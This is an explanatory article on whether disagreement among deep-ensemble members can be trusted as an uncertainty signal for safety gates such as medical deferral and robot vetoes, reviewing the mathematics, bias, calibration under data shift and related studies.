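# Can ensemble disagreement be trusted where safety decisions depend on it?

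## What is ensemble disagreement, and which safety decisions rest on it?

Ensemble disagreement is how much the predictions of several machine-learning models trained for the same task differ on one input. Engineers treat it as a measure of the models' uncertainty. For example, a hospital system might act on a predicted probability of cancer if five networks return nearly the same value for an ultrasound image, but send the image to a radiologist if the values differ widely. Engineers use disagreement partly because computing it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can check every input at the moment of decision.

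A single network provides less information than an ensemble about whether to trust its answer. It assigns its chosen answer a probability, called its confidence, but that number can be high without good reason. Google PAIR's interactive explainer *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* describes a handwritten-digit classifier that labels a shoe as a "2" with 100% confidence. The classifier must choose one of the ten digits because it has no "not a digit" option.

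### Building a deep ensemble

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) describe the method that most later work follows. They give several copies of one network different random starting weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output), then train each copy separately on the full training set, in a different random order. The training loss is a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. For a new input, the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the members' probabilities. They recommend five members, and most of the gain comes from the first few. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

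Copies of one design trained on identical data can still disagree, because a large network can fit the same data in many ways and its random starting values influence which of them training finds. An older method called bagging forces differences by giving each member a random resample of the data, which on average contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got worse results with bagging and found that random starting values and random data ordering were enough. *Deep Ensembles* (2019), a DeepMind study, compared networks by the functions they had learned. Networks with different starting values ended up in entirely different "modes", or families of solutions, while networks saved at different points in a single training run stayed within one mode in their predictions, even when their weights had changed a lot.

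Ensemble members tend to give similar answers close to the training data, since each has fitted the same examples. Elsewhere, training generally doesn't constrain their answers. Google PAIR explains that each network may make an overconfident prediction there, but different networks make different predictions, so their average has low confidence.

This is only a tendency. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. Disagreement grows on an unfamiliar input only if the members happen to respond to that input differently. The original experiments contain a small counterexample. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on digits and tested it on letters. Uncertainty on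 the letters rose as they added members, as intended, but the members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

The meaning of disagreement also depends on what varied between the members. The members of a deep ensemble differ only in the randomness of their training, so their spread leaves out how different the models would have been with another sample of data. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimated both sources of variation by training ensembles on many randomly reweighted versions of a dataset. Training randomness contributed more, which is how they explain why deep ensembles work as well as they do. However, their theory assumes that the network can represent the true rule, and that assumption fails in exactly the cases where every member has the same flaw.

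Disagreement means something somewhat different when the ensemble is built in other ways. Medical-imaging teams often reuse the models from cross-validation, a testing routine that trains each model on a different part of the data. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) found that deep ensembles outline structures in images about as accurately as these cross-validation models, with better calibration and better detection of failures. The cross-validation models did match the differences between human annotators more closely on some datasets. In ensembles built to save computation, disagreement can lose its value as a signal altogether. BatchEnsemble, for example, derives all its members from one shared set of weights. These members compute nearly the same function, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), so their agreement carries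 very little information.

### Measuring the spread

When each member returns a single number, such as a pressure or the probability of "yes", the natural measure of disagreement is the variance, which is the average squared distance of the members' outputs from their mean. In some ensembles, each member outputs a mean and a variance, and the variance estimates the noise in the outcome. The total variance of the prediction is then the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means, and only the second term measures disagreement.

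For probabilities over a set of possible answers, the usual choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which rests on entropy. Entropy measures how undecided a probability distribution is. For a yes/no question with probability p of "yes" it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which equals 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Averaging the members' probabilities and taking the entropy of the result gives the total uncertainty of the ensemble, and this total splits exactly into two parts:

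entropy of the mean = average member entropy + disagreement.

The disagreement in this identity is the Jensen-Shannon divergence of the members. Many authors call it mutual information, because it is also how much one would expect to learn about the answer by finding out which member is the right model. It is never negative, because the entropy of the mean distribution is at least the average entropy of the members, and it is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. It also equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between each member and the mean. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues summed these divergences instead of averaging them, so their disagreement score is this disagreement multiplied by the number of members.

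Four members and one yes/no question are enough to see how the identity behaves. The entropies below are in bits.

| Members' probabilities of "yes" | Entropy of the mean | Average member entropy | Disagreement | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

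If all four members of an ensemble give "yes" a probability of 0.5, their average is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 if two members give 0.99 and the other two give 0.01, so a system that uses only the average can't distinguish these cases, even though they call for different responses. For a fair coin, 0.5 is the right answer from every member, and further training would change nothing. But when the members are split between 0.99 and 0.01, two of them are badly wrong, and more data might show which two.

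The case where all four members give "yes" a probability of 0.99 matters most for safety. Disagreement is then zero whether "yes" is right or wrong, because the formula doesn't use the correct answer.

When two members give "yes" a probability of 0.6 and two give it 0.4, their votes would split evenly, but the measured disagreement is only 0.03 bits because each member leans so slightly. Gillis and Trappenberg list this among the known criticisms of the entropy-based score, which stays low when members give vague but distinct distributions.

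Variance and Jensen-Shannon divergence can also rank inputs differently. If half the members predict 0.01 and half predict 0.21, their variance is the same as if half predicted 0.4 and half predicted 0.6, but their divergence is about three times as large. Jain and Bates derive that, with plenty of training data, the divergence is roughly the variance divided by 2p(1 − p), up to the choice of logarithm, so the same variance gives a larger divergence when the true probability p is close to 0 or 1. A cut-off tuned for one measure therefore cannot simply be reused for the other.

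### What the spread is supposed to detect

The two parts of the identity correspond roughly to two kinds of uncertainty. By convention, the average member entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome and would remain even with more data. Disagreement represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data or a better model.

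The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is only a convention. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the same variability can count as either, depending on the class of models and their input features. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, a study of robot planning, Khan and Šiljak (2026) conclude that, in practice, whatever a model cannot identify from its inputs behaves like irreducible noise for that model, even if a differently built one could learn it.

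Epistemic uncertainty should matter most when conditions differ from those of training, which can happen in more than one way. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule from input to outcome stays the same. For example, new lighting in a robot's workspace changes every camera image but not the physics. Under concept shift, the rule itself changes, and the inputs may look the same as before. If the floor becomes slippery, a push that used to move a block a short way now sends it sliding, even though the picture taken before the push looks no different. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the model was trained on, such as the shoe shown to the digit classifier.

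Ensembles are better at detecting some of these changes than others. Each member's prediction depends only on its weights and its input, so if a concept shift leaves the input unchanged, the predictions and their spread stay the same too. The ensemble can then signal the shift only once later observations reflect it, and only if the members use those observations.

### Four kinds of gate

A score affects safety only when a rule, called a gate, turns it into a decision. The simplest gates defer to a person. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, built one to decide which thyroid nodules need a needle biopsy. They trained five networks and computed the mutual information of their outputs for each image. The system deferred images above a cut-off to a radiologist, with the cut-off set so that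 about 80% of the images used for tuning would pass. For images that passed, it suggested no biopsy if the probability of malignancy was low, recommended biopsy if it was high, and deferred to the radiologist if it was in between. In a retrospective test on 5,000 images, the system recommended biopsy for 60.0%, suggested none for 8.9% and deferred on 31.1%.

A veto blocks or replaces an action. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a robot safety filter, UNISafe, that treats a predicted situation as unsafe when an ensemble's predictions diverge too far. A penalty leaves the action available but makes it less attractive. MOPO, a method for training a controller from recorded data, subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the reward, and developers of language models have tried similar penalties on the reward models that score outputs during training. An alarm only warns whoever is using the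 system. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, ran five networks beside a commercial detector of brain bleeds to flag doubtful results, though in 138 of 2,919 cases all five agreed with a wrong answer.

The consequences of a mistake depend on the kind of gate. A needless deferral takes up some of a radiologist's time, whereas a needless veto may stop a robot in the middle of a task. A missed case can also be worse with an autonomous robot, since there may be nobody to notice it. When disagreement is subtracted from an option's score as a penalty, the system searches for options that still score well, so it favours those on which the members agree, whether for good reasons or bad.

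### Three tests that measure different things

Whether such a score is any good depends on the test, and results from one test often pass for results on another.

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its predictions are right. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. The common summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct predictions, weighted by the number of cases in the bin. The thyroid ensemble had an error of 1.4 percentage points on the 5,000 images, which is very good. But calibration alone is a weak requirement for a gate, because a classifier that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is useless for picking out the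 errors.

AUROC measures how well a score picks out errors by ranking them above correct cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct case, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The same calculation can test whether a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Multiplying every score by the same positive factor doesn't change AUROC, but it can change calibration substantially.

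Tangsali and colleagues found that an ensemble's intervals can have the right coverage even when its spread fails to identify some unfamiliar inputs. They trained five networks to predict air pressure and friction on the surface of fastback cars, then tested them on fastbacks, notchbacks and estates. At first, the ensemble's nominal 95% intervals contained only 68% of the true values for fastbacks. Multiplying the spread by factors between 2.6 and 3.4, fitted on separate fastbacks, raised coverage to about 95% for all three body styles. But when the researchers used the average spread to tell unfamiliar cars from fastbacks, AUROC was 0.88 for estates and 0.56 for notchbacks, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Failing to identify notchbacks mattered little, since the pressure error was only about 4% larger for them than for fastbacks. For estates, the error was 35% larger,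 while the spread was 11% larger.

A gate, however, divides the ranking at a single cutoff, set either by a threshold or by the number of cases people have time to review, and what matters is which errors fall on the wrong side. Error capture is the share of all errors that a score places within the review budget. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases, makes 100 errors, and has reviewers for 500 cases. One score ranks 90 of the errors above every correct case and the other ten below every correct case. A second score ranks all 100 errors just below the highest-scoring tenth of the correct cases. Both have an AUROC of exactly 0.90, but the first captures 90 errors within the budget and the second captures none, because 990 correct cases rank above the errors.

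The former score has a problem too. Its ten missed errors are at the very bottom of the list, as they would be if all the members agreed on a wrong answer, so reviewers would reach them only after checking everything else.

Sadib and colleagues reported all three kinds of result, and they do not agree. Calibration was excellent. Variance and ordinary confidence both ranked errors better than the mutual information that the gate used, although no score was best on every triage outcome. At the threshold, 14 of 3,574 malignant images received a suggestion of no biopsy. The researchers then applied a stricter version of the gate, fixed in advance, to images from a different collection. Calibration error rose to 0.19, and the gate sent 83.7% of the images to a radiologist. Deferring that often is cautious, but it leaves radiologists with most of the work.

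Deep ensembles perform well on average. *probly* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, found no universal ranking because its tasks test different components of uncertainty, but deep ensembles were consistently among the best for anyone who needs one method for all of them. Averages consist mostly of ordinary cases, though, and people install safety gates to catch the few unusual ones. A good average score therefore doesn't show whether disagreement rises on the cases a gate is meant to catch. In one test of language models on medical questions, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that 13.4% of the unanimous first-round answers were wrong.

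## What can disagreement reveal about error, and what can it not?

An exact identity links disagreement to error. Suppose M members predict the numbers f₁ to f_M for one input. Let f̄ be the mean of these predictions and y the true value. Each member's error is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the truth:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives two squared terms and a cross term, which is 2(f̄ − y) times the average of fᵢ − f̄. The cross term is zero, because deviations from a mean always cancel out. That leaves

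average member error = error of the mean + variance among members,

where "error" means squared error. Of these three quantities, only the variance is available before anyone knows y.

Suppose five members predict 10.1, 9.9, 10.0, 10.2 and 9.8. Their mean is 10 and their variance is 0.02, whatever the truth is.

| True value | Average member error | Error of the mean | Variance among members |
|---|---|---|---|
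| 10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 14 | 16.02 | 16 | 0.02 |

A gate that uses the variance treats these two cases the same, although the ensemble is exactly right in the first and off by 4 in the second.

The identity implies that the variance can never exceed the members' average squared error. A large variance therefore proves that this average error is large, but a small variance puts no upper limit on it. Even a large variance doesn't show that the ensemble's own answer is bad. If two members predict 6 and 14 and the truth is 10, the variance is 16 but the ensemble's mean is exactly right.

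The error in predicted probabilities can be split in a similar way. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual outcome. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the outcome is partly random. They split the rest of the average member's loss into a "visible" part, which combining the members removes, and an "invisible" part, which remains in the combined prediction. The match with squared error is closest when the ensemble averages the logarithms of its members' probabilities, because the visible part then depends only on the predictions. Deep ensembles average the probabilities themselves, so the visible part also depends on the outcome. The Jensen-Shannon divergence then only approximates the visible part, though the approximation is good when the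 members' predictions are close together.

### Bias that every member has

The same algebra shows which errors more members can fix. Suppose that training the network again and again, with new random choices each time, gives predictions with a long-run average of μ and a variance of v. The expected squared error of an ensemble of M such networks is then

(μ − y)² + v/M.

The difference μ − y is the bias. Disagreement estimates v, the source of error that averaging reduces. It contains no information about bias, which stays the same however many members the ensemble has. If the truth is 14 and training reliably produces networks that predict about 10, a thousand members agreeing on about 10 will look even more convincing than five members agreeing on it.

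Which errors count as bias here depends on what the engineers varied. Members of a deep ensemble have the same training data, labels, input features and architecture, so an error from any of these can affect every member in the same way. Also varying the architecture or the data could expose some of these errors, to the extent that separately built models make different mistakes.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue on these grounds that the common estimates of epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete". They list five sources of it:

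- approximation error, when no network of the chosen design can represent the true rule
- estimation bias, when limited data and regularisation (techniques that keep a network from fitting noise) pull every solution away from the truth in the same direction
- data uncertainty, because another sample of training data would have produced a different model
- procedural uncertainty, from random starting weights and data order
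- distributional uncertainty, from a change between training and use.

The variance of a deep ensemble is designed to capture only the fourth.

Jiménez and colleagues also object that ensembles count bias as aleatoric uncertainty, as though more data or a better model couldn't reduce it. When a network predicts both a mean and a noise variance, it learns the variance from how far the training outcomes fall from its own predicted mean. In an earlier derivation that they use, the expected learned variance is the true noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean. If a network is systematically off by 2 in a region with no noise, it will tend to predict a noise variance of about 4 there.

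They demonstrated both problems on a made-up regression task with a single input between 0 and 1. On the left of this range, the true curve oscillates rapidly and there is almost no noise. On the right, the curve is simple but the noise is large. A ten-member deep ensemble failed to follow the curve on the left. It overestimated the noise there, and its members hardly disagreed.

To find out how much variance the ensemble missed, the researchers drew 20 fresh datasets from the known rule and trained ten networks on each. They used the variance across all 200 networks as the reference. With 100 training points per dataset, the reference variance averaged 0.041, while the deep ensemble's own variance averaged 0.007, about a sixth as much. With 500 points, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004. Ensembles trained on random resamples of one dataset did no better (0.006 with 100 points and 0.003 with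 500), even though resampling is supposed to imitate drawing fresh data. Some approximate Bayesian methods greatly overestimated the reference variance.

We can't tell from a one-dimensional toy problem how large these gaps are in a medical or robotic system. The same pattern did appear on a real regression dataset, which the researchers split into 100 separate parts to imitate fresh samples. The argument about bias follows from the identity, so it doesn't depend on the size of the gaps.

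Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately on held-out data. A gate might also use total uncertainty to catch bias that the ensemble members have modeled as noise. That would only help on inputs similar to the training data, because a network has no training errors on unfamiliar inputs from which to learn a larger variance.

Methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty had already done badly in a large test. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh compared 12 methods that estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, including deep ensembles. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, where 1 means that both rank the images identically. Some correlation is natural, because ambiguous images are also rarer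 in the training data, but they found, using the disagreement of human annotators, that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45. They reduced the correlation to 0.15 by pairing a detector of unfamiliar images with a single network's ordinary confidence, so the data don't make a high correlation unavoidable.

This correlation may do little harm in a gate that only has to find likely errors of any kind. It matters more if the system responds differently to the two kinds, for example by collecting more data when disagreement is high and accepting the risk when only the noise estimate is high.

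### The best case for disagreement

Jain and Bates give the strongest theoretical defence of ensemble disagreement. They aim to estimate the epistemic uncertainty of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who starts with a prior probability for every possible setting of the model's parameters and updates these probabilities on the data. This uncertainty is the spread of predictions that remains after updating, measured by mutual information. It is infeasible to compute directly for a large network.

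They prove that the ratio between this ideal quantity and the disagreement among models fitted to randomly reweighted copies of the data tends to 1 as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true rule, the prior doesn't exclude that rule, the data can single out one setting of the parameters, and predictions change smoothly with the parameters. Under standard statistical theory, bias then becomes negligible compared with spread, so the spread describes most of the model's remaining error.

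Their work is relevant to deep ensembles because they found that training randomness contributes more to this disagreement than reweighting does. The reweighting part was 11% as large as the training-randomness part on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs), 30% on ImageNet, 37% on news articles and 66% on a set of 900 skin-lesion images. An ordinary deep ensemble reproduced the training-randomness part well, with rank correlations of at least 0.94, so it captured most of an estimate that is correct in the limit.

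This argument has a gap. The theorem assumes that each reweighted dataset has one best-fitting model and that training finds it. If that were so, random starting weights would make no difference, but in the experiments they caused most of the disagreement. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the largest component of the disagreement. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumptions about the true rule and about a unique solution are doubtful for deep networks.

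Their results also look hard to reconcile with the toy regression, where the ensemble captured only a sixth of the variance. This may be partly because one study reweighted a single dataset while the other drew new ones. Small samples may also matter, since the skin-lesion set was the smallest of the four and had the largest reweighting share. But ImageNet had a larger share than CIFAR-10 despite being much bigger, so size can't be the full explanation.

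Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, directly challenges the link between training randomness and lack of knowledge. In one example, a hidden switch determines whether the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 90% of the time or 10% of the time. All the available data come from a second kind of question, whose answers are fair coin flips and carry no information about the switch. Not knowing the switch's setting creates 0.368 nats of epistemic uncertainty (a nat is about 1.44 bits). More data from the second kind of question would never reduce it, but a few answers to the first kind would.

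Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 by the end, while the true value stayed at 0.368. This happens because a network with no information about the switch minimizes its expected log loss by answering 50%, so good training brings every member to that answer and their disagreement disappears. The networks aren't overconfident, so a gate based on ordinary confidence would defer, but a gate based only on disagreement would let the case through.

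This result applies to networks trained across many versions of a problem, so that they learn how to hedge. A deep ensemble trained once on a single dataset is closer to Young's other example, a linear model with more adjustable weights than training examples, so that the random starting weights decide which of many perfect fits training finds. The disagreement at an input x is

α² ‖Px‖²,

where α is the scale of the random starting weights and Px is the part of x that lies in directions the training data never covered. Doubling α quadruples the disagreement without changing what anyone knows about the problem. This also limits the advice to treat disagreement as a lower bound. It is always a lower bound on the average member's squared error, but it can exceed the uncertainty of an ideal Bayesian by any factor.

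Young's conclusion that disagreement reflects the training procedure and not epistemic uncertainty is somewhat too strong for gates. If the ideal reasoner's prior treats all directions alike, with scale τ, the correct variance is τ² ‖Px‖², so the ensemble's variance is off by the same factor, (α/τ)², at every input. The ensemble would therefore rank inputs perfectly by epistemic uncertainty, and a threshold tuned on examples could account for the factor. But the formula still rules out reading the ensemble's variance itself as the amount of epistemic uncertainty.

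### When agreement would be a guarantee

Agreement does limit every member's error if at least one member is close to the truth. If some member is within a distance ε of the truth and no two members differ by more than d, then every member is within ε + d of the truth. In the example above, the predictions differ by at most 0.4, so if any one of them were within 0.1 of the truth, all five would be within 0.5. With a true value of 14, no member is close, and we can't tell this from the predictions alone.

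*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a safety rule. It describes a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether a proposed action might cause harm, the correct member may lose. But if it adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, that number can't be lower than the correct member's, so an action is safe if even the most pessimistic member considers it safe.

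Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the mathematical version weights them by their posterior probability, which is their probability given the data. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The system then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories it kept. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this value never falls below the true probability of harm for any action. The result holds even if the data aren't independent samples from a fixed source.

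Such a guarantee can greatly reduce what an agent achieves. Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated agent that chose repeatedly among ten actions, where a reward above a set limit counted as harm and ended the run. The agent considered 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start. For 95% assurance, α must then be below 0.05/1,024, about 1 in 20,000, so the guardrail has to take very improbable theories into account. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action and the agent earned little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, harm was frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing harm. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over the theories.

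All of this requires the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. The simulation met this condition because the researchers drew the true rule from the same 1,024 rules that the agent considered. If the true theory isn't among those considered, more data will favour the theories whose predictions of the observations are closest to its own, and one of those could still be wrong about a harm that never appeared in the data.

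A deep ensemble is much further from meeting the condition. Its members are a few solutions that one training procedure happened to produce, and nothing ensures that any of them is approximately right on a given input. A gate that uses the most pessimistic member is more cautious than one that uses the mean, but it has no guarantee of this kind.

In later work from the same line of research, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an AI system trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior and to block actions it predicts to be harmful. Their safety result is relative to that posterior, not to the truth. They note that the posterior can be wrong if the model is misspecified, the data are insufficient or the prior is bad, and they leave open whether a finite dataset would contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

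### Disagreement in larger models

Disagreement can also shrink for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, observed that if single networks vary independently with variance v, averages of k networks vary with variance v/k. An ensemble whose members are themselves large ensembles will therefore show almost no disagreement, even on inputs where the individual networks differ widely. Kirsch tested this by grouping 24 image classifiers in different ways and showing them photographs of house numbers, which they had never been trained to recognise. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, the disagreement between groups fell towards zero and became slightly worse at separating these photographs from familiar ones.

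Kirsch hypothesizes that one large network behaves like an average of many small ones, because each layer adds up the contributions of many units. If so, ensembles of wide networks should disagree less than ensembles of narrow ones. When Kirsch trained ten-member ensembles on handwritten digits and made the networks up to 128 times wider, accuracy on digits barely changed, but mean disagreement fell from 0.040 to 0.010 on digits and from 0.228 to 0.110 on pictures of clothing, which the networks had not seen in training.

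Although the wider networks disagreed less, AUROC for telling clothing from digits rose from 0.82 to 0.85, because disagreement fell proportionally more on digits than on clothing. But a threshold set on the narrow networks would have missed many more of the clothing images if applied to the wider ones. Detection doesn't always improve with width, either, and Kirsch cites earlier experiments by Fellaji and Pennerath in which it became significantly worse when similar networks learned to classify small photographs.

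To test the hypothesis, Kirsch searched a single wide network for ten different sub-networks that could each still classify digits. Their mean disagreement on images of clothing was 0.086, fairly close to the 0.114 of a real ensemble of equally wide networks. So a large network does contain parts that can disagree. This is consistent with internal averaging but, as Kirsch says, doesn't prove that averaging causes the collapse. The search also rewarded differences between the sub-networks, so some disagreement was expected.

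Later tests suggest that size is only part of the explanation. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensemble members of standard size made nearly identical predictions. Graph neural networks make predictions about each item by combining information from the items connected to it, and this smoothing limits how much the members can differ. Under covariate shift, the members kept agreeing even as their errors grew, and using an ensemble improved log loss by less than 3%.

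Results for language models are more favourable to ensembles. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared pairs of models of similar size, from small networks that predict single characters to publicly released language models. Disagreement fell slowly as size increased. In their fitted curves, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces disagreement by 17% to 37% and the invisible part of the error by 32% to 53%, so the visible share of the reducible error grows.

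This is encouraging, but the size of that share is uncertain. To calculate it, the researchers had to estimate how much of the loss is unavoidable, and nobody knows exactly how unpredictable text is. They also checked individual passages, using a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. In the larger public models, disagreement tracked the distance from that reference better than a single model's entropy did. But this check can't detect errors that the reference model also makes.

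Disagreement also depended on how much training the members shared. Separate training runs take a lot of compute, so engineers often train one model most of the way and then make several versions of it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that members that separated halfway through training disagreed about 63% less than fully independent runs. When members shared most of their training and then adjusted only a small set of added weights, using a popular low-compute method called LoRA, disagreement was lower by a further factor of two to four.

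## Are ensembles still calibrated when the data change?

The inputs a system receives in use rarely match its training data exactly, so a gate needs probabilities that stay accurate as the inputs change. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of methods on changed data. They trained classifiers on ordinary data and then altered the test data step by step. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each, producing 80 altered versions of each test set. Blurring a picture of a dog changes the input but not the correct label, so this is a covariate shift. They also rotated handwritten digits and replaced a growing share of the entries in online advertising records with random ones.

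The researchers compared an ensemble of ten networks with a single network and with several ways of improving one, including temperature scaling and dropout. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes every answer less confident, and engineers choose the value that gives the best probabilities on held-out data. Dropout runs the same network many times, switching off random parts each time, and averages the results.

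The table gives calibration errors, in percentage points, across the 80 altered versions of two photo collections. A quarter of the versions had errors below the lower quartile, and a quarter had errors above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
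| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

At the lower quartile of calibration error, dropout did slightly better than the ensemble on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ensemble's advantage is clearest at the upper quartile, where its error was less than 40% of a single network's on CIFAR-10 and about a third on ImageNet. Networks with twice as many filters (pattern detectors) were no better calibrated on strongly corrupted images, so size alone doesn't explain the ensemble's advantage. Five members were enough for most of the gain.

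But every method got worse as the corruption grew stronger. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, followed the same protocol on CIFAR-10. On clean images, their deep ensemble was right 95.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.7 points. At the strongest corruption, it was right 57.5% of the time and had a calibration error of 20.6 points. If nearly all of that calibration error was overconfidence, as is usual on corrupted images, the ensemble's average confidence was about 78%. A single network's calibration error rose from 3.4 to 32.3 points. The ensemble's disagreement rose almost fivefold with the corruption, but its error rate rose about ninefold.

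Ovadia and colleagues also found that ensembles did not always do best. On the advertising data, the ensemble's median calibration error was 10.0 points, against 9.7 for a single network and 8.5 for dropout, although the ensemble had the best overall probability score at most levels of shift. On digits, a Bayesian method did better under strong shifts, but it was hard to get working on larger problems. The most worrying result came from a test that mixed DNA from familiar and unfamiliar bacteria. Ensembles were the best method on this test, but fewer than 65% of their answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

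### New scanners, hospitals and populations

Results on artificial changes, such as blurring a photograph, don't always hold for natural ones. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks and tested them on changes that happen in practice. For mammograms, they trained on images from one scanner and tested on images from five others. For chest X-rays, they trained on one public collection and tested on 25,000 images from another. Their eye photographs came from the United States, India and France, taken with equipment ranging from high-quality scanners to phone cameras. Other tasks involved tissue slides from hospitals with different staining, wildlife photographs from new locations, and sketches or clip art in place of photographs. Some of these changes also altered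 how common each class was, so they weren't pure covariate shifts.

Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than their members on both the original and the shifted data, whichever calibration method the researchers used. The paper plots these gains for each task but doesn't combine them into a single number, so it's better evidence that ensembling improves calibration than of how much it does.

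These ensembles also differed from standard deep ensembles. The researchers drew the three members at random from 420 models they had already trained, and that total matches exactly one model for each combination of task, architecture or pretrained starting point, and training loss. Three members with the same training loss must therefore have differed in architecture or pretraining, not only in their random starting weights. Some of the benefit may come from that extra variety.

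The best results came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad image collections and then adapted to a specific task. Even single fine-tuned models were much better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. In a comparison of equally large networks, this was attributed to pretraining rather than size. But fine-tuning one foundation model five times may not bring the same benefit from ensembling, because members that share most of their training disagree less.

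Roschewitz and colleagues also compared applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging with applying it to the ensemble afterwards. Scaling the members first gave lower calibration error on the shifted data in every task, but higher error on the original data in five of the eight. The reason for this trade-off also explains why some earlier studies found ensembles no better calibrated than their members.

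### How averaging can make calibration worse

Averaging generally makes predictions less confident. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, point out that this improves calibration only if the members were overconfident. If the members were calibrated, their average will be underconfident.

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and two models rely on independent clues, each right 80% of the time. Each model assigns 80% probability to the answer its clue favours, so each is perfectly calibrated. When both clues favour "yes", the models' average is still 80%, but "yes" is correct about 94% of the time, so the average is too low.

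Rahaman and Thiery prove a general version of this for yes/no questions. Their score for a model that gives "yes" a probability of p is the expected value of

(outcome − p)² − p(1 − p),

where the outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The score is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. In terms of the variance among members, averaged over all inputs, their result is

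score of the ensemble = average score of the members − 2 × variance among members.

So the more the members disagree, the more confidence averaging removes, whether or not they had too much of it.

The size of the effect is clear from their test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8 | 9.8 |
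| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4 | 5.9 |
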